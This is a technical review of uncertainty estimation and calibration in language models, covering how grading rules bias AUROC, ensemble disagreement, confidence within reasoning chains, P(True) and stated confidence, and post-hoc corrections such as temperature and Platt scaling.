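An AUROC for free-text answers depends on the rule used to mark them right or wrong. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between an answer and a reference, and count an answer as right if it scores above 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference, so it is marked wrong. The sentence also has a lower sequence probability than the single word, so this incorrect label raises the AUROC of sequence probability.

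Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that shared biases of this kind distort AUROC systematically. Random marking errors only pull every measure's AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any measure. When they compared eight uncertainty measures under seven marking rules, on four models and four question sets, the ranking of the measures changed with the rule. Answer length, used by itself as an uncertainty measure, was competitive under the overlap rules but came last when another language model judged the answers.

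Language-model judges were the most accurate graders and the least affected by answer length when compared against human labels for 450 answers. But if the same model both judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty estimates, its mistakes can inflate the result. Farquhar and colleagues used a language model as a judge in their main comparison, so it may be less exposed to length bias than older comparisons. However, semantic entropy computed from sequence probabilities can itself vary with length.

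### Variability and ignorance

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the world, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a larger network could reduce. Entropy does not distinguish between them. It is the same when a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 as when it gives each of two towns a probability of 0.5 of being a composer's birthplace, although the model could have learned the birthplace but not the result of the toss. Semantic entropy has the same limitation. It will be high for the request "Name a river in Europe", even if the model knows every river on the continent.

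For a fully calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the two kinds add up:

average entropy of the predictions = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

Model A from the discussion of pretraining illustrates the formula. It always gave a token a probability of 0.7 because it could not distinguish two kinds of context. Its entropy is 0.611 and that of a perfect predictor is 0.509, so the difference of 0.102 is epistemic. Suppose instead that the token followed 70% of the time in every context. Model A would still give 0.7 and still be calibrated, but all 0.611 would be aleatoric. A single predicted distribution is therefore not enough to tell these two situations apart.

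Comparing several models adds some of the missing information. Separately trained models should all give heads on a fair coin a probability of 0.5, but they may disagree about a birthplace. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine these models by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, which averages the models' log-odds between any two outcomes. The models' average loss minus the loss of the combined prediction measures their disagreement. If two models give one of two possible outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0, the combined log-odds are 1.10 (a probability of 0.75), and the disagreement is 0.112. If both give 0.5 to an outcome that happens 90% of the time, the disagreement is zero, even though both lack the same knowledge.

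Most epistemic uncertainty is of this shared kind. The next table shows how much of the epistemic uncertainty on recent web text was revealed by disagreement between base models that differed only in their random seeds.

| Family | Smallest models | Share revealed | Largest models | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million parameters | 8.1% | 405 million | 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million | 5.3% | 1.28 billion | 11.8% |
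| Delphi | 447 million | 9.3% | 9.7 billion | 14.4% |

Disagreement makes up a larger share of the uncertainty in larger models because shared error shrinks faster than disagreement. In the Delphi fits, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers disagreement by 37% and shared error by 53%. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives a share of 17% to 20% for the families with different seeds, so most of the uncertainty would still not show up as disagreement.

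These percentages depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure. The table uses the highest value that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider possible, which gives the highest shares. At the lowest value in their range, Delphi's 14.4% would be 8.7%. The share still rises with size at every value in that range.

Ensembles that take less compute to train show less disagreement between their models. Sharing the first half of training removes an estimated 63% of it. Training different LoRA adapters on a late checkpoint reduces disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with full training from the same point. Sampling repeatedly from one model does not create an ensemble, because every sample comes from the same distribution.

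Disagreement between models can still help locate gaps in knowledge. For the largest Qwen pair, it explained 54% of the variation in estimated epistemic uncertainty across contexts, while a single model's entropy explained 10%. But the estimate used Qwen2.5-72B as a stand-in for the truth, so it would miss any gap that the whole family shares.

### After a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their answer. By the time they reach the answer token, the text has usually settled what it will be. Suppose 60% of a model's chains on a problem conclude "42" and 40% conclude "36", and each chain then repeats its own conclusion with a probability of 0.999. The log-odds of the answer token are 6.9 in every chain. But the log-odds that a new chain will conclude "42" are only about 0.41, because

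P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer | chain)

and nearly all of the uncertainty is in P(chain).

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case with models that answer questions about images. A model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with all its earlier text still in context. The first answer had a log-probability clearly below zero, but after one round the log-probability rose almost to zero, which is near certainty. In ordinary use, answers that appeared more often in the reasoning also tended to have higher probabilities, even when they were wrong.

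Confidence often changes abruptly within a chain of reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks confidence in the eventual answer on a scale from 0, the level without any reasoning, to 1, the level after the full chain. On a set of mathematics problems, most of the values for gpt-oss-20b were close to 0 or 1, and in most chains a single sentence moved the value from near 0 to near 1. gemma-4-26B often made this jump after 13% to 23% of its chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

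Some methods save computation by using the model's confidence during reasoning to decide when to stop. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes one called DEER, which interrupts the chain of reasoning, adds text that calls for a final answer, and computes a confidence from the trial answer's tokens. High confidence suggests that more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a chain can settle on a mistake. *TERMINATOR* (2026) observes that token confidence jumps where the answer first appears, and instead trains a system to find the stopping point.

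Log-odds may still help rank answers by reliability when the answer tokens are all nearly certain, as the results for the reinforcement-learning model in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* suggest. Log-odds of 6 and 12 both give a probability that rounds to 1.00, but the answers may not be equally reliable. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) instead scores only the reasoning, on the grounds that answer tokens can have high probability regardless of the reasoning's quality.

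### Token confidence along the chain

DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced, uses confidence within the chains to improve a majority vote. Its token confidence is the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens at a position:

C = −(1/k) × Σ ln p_j

The measure C is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other tokens then have very low log-probabilities. With k = 20 and the other 19 tokens equally likely, C is 7.2 when the leading token has probability 0.99 and 3.5 when it has probability 0.5. When the leading token is almost certain, C is roughly its average pairwise log-odds against the others, so C keeps growing as the token's probability levels off near 1.

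DeepConf averages this number over windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A chain's score may be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. The system then keeps the highest-scoring chains and weights their votes by confidence. The table uses mathematics competitions from 2025 to compare a plain majority vote among 512 chains with a weighted vote among the top 10% of them, scored by their last 2,048 tokens.

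| Model | Test | One chain | Majority of 512 | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The filter beat the plain vote in most combinations of model and test, but keeping only a few chains can remove the ones that would have corrected a confident mistake. Each test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but every run drew on the same problems and the same pool of chains, so the average doesn't show how much the gains would vary on new problems.

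DeepConf can also stop weak chains early. It runs 16 chains to the end, sets a threshold from their scores, and stops any later chain whose window confidence falls below it. This used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than running every chain in full.

The score may partly measure chain length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 chains for each of 500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong chains for the same problem.

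| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter chains first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence, adjusted for length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After the adjustment for length, the confidence score was no better than chance. Mallappa traces this to slow drifts in confidence, which averaging over a long window does not remove. The average has more time to drift down in a longer chain, so its minimum tends to be lower. Within single long chains on MATH500, the minimum fell by 0.74 as the chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the same token confidences, which destroys the drifts.

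This doesn't prove that DeepConf's gains come from length. Mallappa used a much smaller model and easier problems, and many of the chains were shorter than one window. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong finished chains to compare. But the result means that any test of chain confidence should include length as a baseline. When used to stop chains early, the DeepConf rule did not beat simply sampling fewer chains.

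Another approach relies on variation between the chains. In *MARS* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues collect each running chain's current answer every 2,048 tokens and estimate how likely the chain is to change it. Generation stops when the leading answer would stay ahead after the expected changes, even if they all went to one rival. Suppose the leader has 300 votes and its closest rival has 150. Each switch from the leader to the rival reduces the lead by two votes. If 60 of the leader's chains are still running and each has a 25% chance of switching, the expected reduction is 60 × 0.25 × 2 = 30 votes, so the lead of 150 is safe. If all 300 were still running with a 40% chance each, the reduction could be 240 votes and generation would continue.

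MARS used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than a full majority vote, and 14% to 29% fewer than a version of DeepConf that already stopped weak chains. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. A simpler rule that stopped once the leading answer had been stable for a while reduced DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT from 70% to 35%. On one HMMT problem, 89% of the chains at first favoured the same wrong answer. However, MARS predicts the result of the full vote, which can also be wrong.

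### Confidence claim by claim

A page of text needs more than one confidence estimate. If a biography contains ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%, and that number doesn't help a reader find the likely mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long answers, using GPT-4 biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They did not regenerate whole sentences because a new sentence might change topic, such as from the person's family to their career, without indicating doubt. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. They measured a claim's uncertainty as the average semantic entropy over its questions, including the original claim among the answers. This separated true claims from false ones better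 than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than an adapted P(True), though P(True) had a slight advantage once the system rejected more than about 20% of the claims.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoid the repeated questions by training a model to split its own draft into claims and write a confidence beside each one. The system drops claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold and writes the final text from the rest. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9% for the fully trained one. On LongFact, a broader set of questions that call for long answers, it rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

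The confidences improved less. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench, another test of long answers, and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. On biographies, AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676 and ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189. The trained model's biographies were far more accurate, but its confidences in their claims were less well calibrated than the original model's.

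## Asking the model how sure it is

Researchers can also ask a model whether an answer is right. To measure P(True), they give the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If "True" has a probability of 0.54 and "False" has 0.18, P(True) is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "85%" or "very likely". It needs only one reply and no access to token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot.

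When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is read as its confidence, regardless of how likely the model was to write it. For example, "85%" means 0.85 even if the model gave that text a probability of 0.4. Confidence phrases must first be converted to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used the values that 123 survey respondents gave such phrases. They also tried assigning each phrase the model's accuracy when it used that phrase, but this already corrects the model's calibration.

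### What the question changes

An answer's probability is the chance that the model will write it, whereas P(True) and stated confidence are estimates of the chance that a given answer is correct. A model asked to name a river in Europe might write "Danube" with a probability of only 0.2, but its P(True) for "Danube" should be close to 1, because "Danube" is one of many correct answers.

However, a model's confidence judgments need not be consistent with one another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models about each of the four options in a multiple-choice question in turn, presenting each option as the model's own answer. Only one option could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100%, but the average confidences added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

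Preference tuning can distort P(True) much as it distorts other answer-token probabilities, because "True" and "False" are themselves answer tokens. If tuning multiplies log-odds by 2.5, a P(True) of 0.60 becomes 0.73. A stated number is less affected. Suppose a model writes "60%" with probability 0.6, and "50%" and "70%" with probability 0.2 each. Multiplying the log-odds between each pair of answers by 2.5 raises the probability of "60%" to 0.89 but leaves the average stated confidence at 60%. Tuning could still shift the stated numbers if raters prefer answers that sound confident. Pretraining also gives little reason to expect accurate numbers, since it teaches a model which numbers people write, and those describe the writers' confidence rather than the model's.

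Stated confidence apparently reflects more than the answer's probability. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces it, mainly on trivia questions. They changed the network's internal vectors at the line break after the answer, which comes before the request for a rating and so can't be influenced by it, and the stated confidence changed too. Swapping in the vector from a question with low confidence lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The vectors at this position also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's log-probability did not. The network therefore seems to evaluate the answer before the request for a rating, but not necessarily accurately. Gemma's AUROC in this setup was 0.71.

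### P(True) in base models

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in their study of Anthropic base models. They first took right and wrong options from existing multiple-choice tests and asked the models about each one separately. The largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated on BIG-Bench except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Judging the model's own answers was harder. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and short computer programs. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved AUROC much less. They may mainly show a base model how often "True" is the right reply in this format. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the rest, and this gap grew with model size.

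Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model than when they came from a larger one. A better model's mistakes are presumably more plausible, and whatever led a model to make a mistake may also lead it to judge that mistake correct.

P(True) improved considerably on tasks with short answers when the model was shown five of its own samples before being asked about one of them. If "James Monroe" appears once in the list and "Thomas Jefferson" twice, the prompt contains evidence that the model was unsure. The gain was smaller for programs and worked mathematics solutions, where samples seldom match word for word and are harder to compare.

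### Two results on stated confidence

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidences chat models stated were often better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They tested the models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The table shows the ECE averaged over the three sets. For the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and only the guess with the highest stated probability counted.

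| Model | Answer probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Asking for several guesses produced most of the halving in ECE for which the paper is often remembered. When models gave one guess and stated their confidence in it, the ECE fell by about a fifth in three models, by less in Claude 2, and not at all in Claude 1. Tian and colleagues compare the effect of listing guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

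Most of these models did not expose their probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 10 answers and taking the share of the most common one. This biases the estimate upward. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one averages a share of 0.62 in 10 samples. Claude's default settings also left out the least likely tokens, which makes samples more alike. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, since using 20 samples instead of 10 made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

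Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse results for stated confidence in the six open-weight models they had tested on MMLU. These are the average ECEs:

| Version | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer shown as the model's | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

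Stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) in all six tuned models when the prompt used the chat template and presented the answer as the model's own. The difference was large in five of the models.

The low ECE of P(True) in base models makes it look a little better than it is. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as for giving every option 25%, so its P(True) contained almost no information about which option was right. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099, which requires distinguishing right options from wrong ones.

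### Where the disagreement comes from

Tian and colleagues mostly compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared it with P(True), so both results could hold for the same model.

They also scored different answers. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model gave, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10 on its own answers and 0.65 over all four options. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two tables. Scoring every option fairly tests whether a model can reject a wrong suggestion, but a user who only wants to know whether to trust the model's answer needs the ECE on the model's own answers.

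The two studies also obtained their confidence numbers differently. Tian and colleagues let the models write them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the log-probability of every percentage from 0 to 100, subtracted its log-probability in a prompt without the question, and kept the percentage with the highest result. The subtraction should remove a model's general preference for some numbers, but the percentage it selects may not be the one the model would have written.

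Scoring is only part of the explanation, because small open models also state poorly calibrated confidences in their own answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with 0.308 for the answer's length-normalised token probability in the prompt that produced it.

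They then kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt in which they read the token probability.

| Measure | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |

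The average ECE barely changed, but the token probabilities went from underconfident to overconfident. On average, changing the prompt shifted the ECE gap between token probability and stated confidence by 0.287, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304. It reversed which measure was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It also reversed the AUROC ranking in eight of the 20. Most of the shift came from the instruction text. When a model decides whether to give its own answer, the natural probability to use is the one read from the prompt that produced the answer. Using a probability from a different prompt can make stated confidence look better than it is by comparison.

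Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored the stated confidence in each chosen answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143. The test may make good judgment look easier than it is, because a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can give appropriately low confidence on these just by recognising the type of question.

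Larger or newer models did not always do well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than older Google models and worse than always stating 50%. Many of its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a similar pattern on science questions, where instruction-tuned models repeatedly stated a few high values that had no relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better.

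The accuracy of a model's stated confidence also depends on the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. Selecting conjectures by stated chance favours those where that chance is too high, so the error would probably be smaller on a random selection. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is also different from judging an existing answer.

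P(True) is not reliably better than stated confidence either. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness, and counted a rating as right if it was close enough to the human one. P(True) had a higher calibration error than stated confidence in three of four open models. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the error was 0.597 for P(True) and 0.459 for stated confidence. The exception was Ministral 8B, with 0.357 for P(True) and 0.540 for stated confidence. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.507 for P(True) and 0.812 for stated confidence in a Gemini model. Which method works better seems to depend on both the model and the task, so anyone who relies on one has to test it on answers like those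 it will judge.

### The same answer from the assistant or the user

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a base model has no explicit information about who wrote an answer in its prompt, but a chat template supplies it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the template to test whether tuned models are more confident in answers presented as their own. One version of the prompt put the answer in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked about it. The other put both the question and the answer in the user's message.

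On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer came from the assistant, by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for phrases. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, the average gaps for the open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result.

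Part of the gap may be reasonable. If an assistant is usually right, its choice of an option is evidence for that option. In the MMLU test this evidence was misleading, because the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen. The percentage and phrase prompts also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may have contributed to the gap.

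An experiment with a different design supports the same conclusion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it. Showing the first choice also raised the model's confidence in that choice.

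Models show a milder form of this preference even when they aren't told who wrote an answer. When Kim and Kang inserted unattributed answers, the models gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. They gave correct reference answers only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, while switching a correct answer from one accepted name to another could raise confidence by 0.114.

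Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It cut the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases (last row of the earlier table). With phrases, the tuned models were then better calibrated than the base models. But lowering every confidence helps any overconfident model, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report whether right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart. The change could also worsen calibration in a model that is already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in all four of ConfidenceBench's categories.

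### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can also describe probabilities that its own outputs do not follow. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer "A" with 70% probability and "B" with 30%. It answered "A" in all 200 calls, but when they asked for the distribution itself, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

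They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing. Changing the temperature would not have closed the gap. A split of 70 to 30 requires a logit difference of 0.85, but for some targets the top two logits differed by more than 14. Reducing 14 to 0.85 requires a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allowed at most 2.

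Tuning made sampling worse in all three model families whose base version was tested. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Training a Qwen base model on more code, without instructions, did not increase the distance. The base models also sampled imperfectly and failed on the targets with five unequal options.

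A model can easily describe a 70/30 split stated in the prompt, because it only has to copy two numbers. A better test of stored knowledge used 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, whose age, sex, income and other characteristics were given in the prompt, the distance between its answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When it was asked once for the distribution of public opinion, the distance was 0.22. On the 25 questions where these direct estimates were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, still smaller than the 0.49 for the simulated people. GPT-4o may have learned some of these percentages from published survey reports, so the result doesn't show that it preserved its base model's probabilities.

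A model can give one answer a probability near 1 and still have usable knowledge of the alternatives. For example, a tuned model that always gives the majority opinion can still report that many people disagree. Training for the best single answer would produce this behavior, which is like that of a person who always says "rain" while thinking it only 60% likely. But a model that knows how opinions vary may still not know when its own answers are wrong.

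In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for information about accuracy inside three open models. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector, to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state, and the two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains information about its accuracy that it doesn't use when stating its confidence.

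The probe for accuracy is good evidence that the information exists in the base model. The directions are weaker evidence that stated confidence doesn't depend on it, because two sets of weights over thousands of numbers can be almost unrelated and still give correlated predictions. For tuned models, Miao and Ungar raise and lower stated confidence with a direction taken from the base model. This doesn't test whether the information about accuracy survived tuning. Tuned models' answer-token probabilities often rank right answers above wrong ones, which is stronger evidence that it did.

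Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed when the model had to answer and rate its confidence in the same reply, and they recommend asking for confidence in a separate prompt. However, when Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo give one guess, asking for its confidence in a second turn worsened calibration, raising the average ECE from 0.230 to 0.301.

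## Correcting probabilities after training

When a model's probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, a simple formula can correct them without changing the model. The formula takes the original probabilities, or the logits behind them, as input. It usually has one or two adjustable numbers, which developers or users fit on questions whose answers they know.

### One number or two

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. Chuan Guo and three co-authors made it a standard correction for neural networks with a 2017 paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The user runs the model on N labelled questions, saves the logits, and looks for the temperature T with the lowest log loss:

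loss(T) = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_T(right answer)

where p_T is the softmax probability after dividing the logits by T. The search is cheap because the saved logits stay the same throughout. Accuracy doesn't change, since any positive T leaves the same option on top. The T = 2.5 that largely fixed Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model was a correction of this kind.

Platt scaling is older than temperature scaling. John Platt devised it in 1999 to turn the raw scores of support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier, into probabilities. For a model that already gives probabilities, Platt scaling adjusts two numbers, the slope a and intercept b of the linear log-odds map, to minimise the same loss. With two possible outcomes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero and T = 1/a.

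Suppose a model judges 400 claims, and its P(True) takes only four values, with 100 claims at each.

| Reported P(True) | Share true | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Without correction, the log loss is 0.732. It falls to 0.641 at T = 2.6 and then rises, reaching 0.653 at T = 5. Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of 0.50, and at T = 2.6 it makes the lowest group worse, raising its probability from 0.20 to 0.37 when only 23% of those claims are true. This model's probabilities are too extreme and also skewed towards "True", and temperature can correct only the first fault. Fitting Platt scaling gives a = 0.51 and b = −0.50, which lowers the loss to 0.619 and matches the share of true claims in all four groups to two decimal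 places. The ECE falls from 0.155 to 0.092 with temperature scaling and to less than 0.01 with Platt scaling.

With 400 claims, the standard errors are about 0.07 for the slope and 0.12 for the intercept. With 40 claims, they would be about 0.22 and 0.38, too large to tell a slope of 0.5 reliably from one of 0.9.

### What an increasing map cannot do

The AUROC in this example is 0.71 before and after either correction, because neither one changes the order of the confidences. Someone who chooses a cutoff by trial on labelled questions will make the same decisions with or without the correction. Calibration matters to people who set the cutoff in advance, or who combine the probability with other numbers, such as the loss from an error.

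Temperature scaling with more than two options is a partial exception, because the corrected confidence depends on all the logits, not just the original confidence. In the four-option example from the beginning, with logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the top answer has a probability of 0.83. Suppose a second question has only one plausible alternative, with a logit 1.5 below that of the top answer, so the top answer has a probability of 0.82. At T = 2.5, the first confidence falls to 0.51 and the second to 0.65, reversing their order.

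Corrected probabilities can also have a low ECE and still be little better than always giving the base rate. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), a model estimated the probability that a memory store covered each of 588 questions. The store covered only 35 of them. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.174 to 0.003, but always giving the base rate of 6% would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0560. The corrected estimates had a Brier score of 0.0519, which is only slightly better.

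### Curves instead of a line

Some reliability curves bend even in log-odds. A beta map, named after the beta distribution, allows for this with three numbers:

true log-odds = a_1 × ln p − a_2 × ln(1 − p) + b

If a_1 and a_2 are equal, the map is Platt scaling. If they differ, the slope is close to a_1 for probabilities near 0 and close to a_2 for probabilities near 1, so the map can correct confident rejections and confident acceptances by different amounts.

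Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function to the data without assuming a formula for its shape. It sorts the answers by confidence and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever a more confident group was right less often. Suppose five answers, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The probability of 1 is based on only two answers, yet it corresponds to infinite log-odds. The flat steps also create ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

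These problems shrink with thousands of labels, and isotonic regression can then follow shapes that a line misses, but the line is usually safer when labels are few. *Knowing the Store* also tested an isotonic map, which left an ECE of 0.015, five times that of Platt scaling.

### Removing a preference for one option

The intercept can sometimes be estimated without labels. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make GPT-3 a better classifier, measures a model's preference by giving it an input with no content. Suppose a prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative. With "N/A" in place of the review, the model still gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, which is log-odds of 1.39. Nothing in the input supports that answer, so the 1.39 must come from the prompt and the model's habits. The method subtracts it from every prediction:

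corrected log-odds = log-odds with the review − log-odds with "N/A"

If the model gives a real review a 0.70 probability of being positive, the log-odds are 0.85. The subtraction lowers them to −0.54, which is a probability of 0.37, so the answer changes from positive to negative. Temperature scaling cannot change the answer. With more than two options, the method divides each option's probability by its probability under the empty input and rescales the results to add up to one.

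This correction changes the intercept but leaves the slope at 1, so a model whose log-odds are stretched stays overconfident. It also assumes that the preference is the same for every input and can be measured with an empty input. When there is no evidence, it gives an even split between the labels. But if 80% of the reviews are positive, the original lean towards "positive" was a sensible prior, and an intercept fitted on labelled reviews would keep it.

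### When tasks need different corrections

Suppose a model's logits are 1.2 times too large on trivia and three times too large on law, and a user fits one temperature, T = 2, to a mixture of yes-or-no questions from both. An answer with an original confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 in either subject, but the true chance of being right is 0.92 in trivia and 0.73 in law. Across equal numbers of such answers, the average accuracy is 0.82, so the pooled data look well calibrated even though the corrected confidence is too low for trivia and too high for law.

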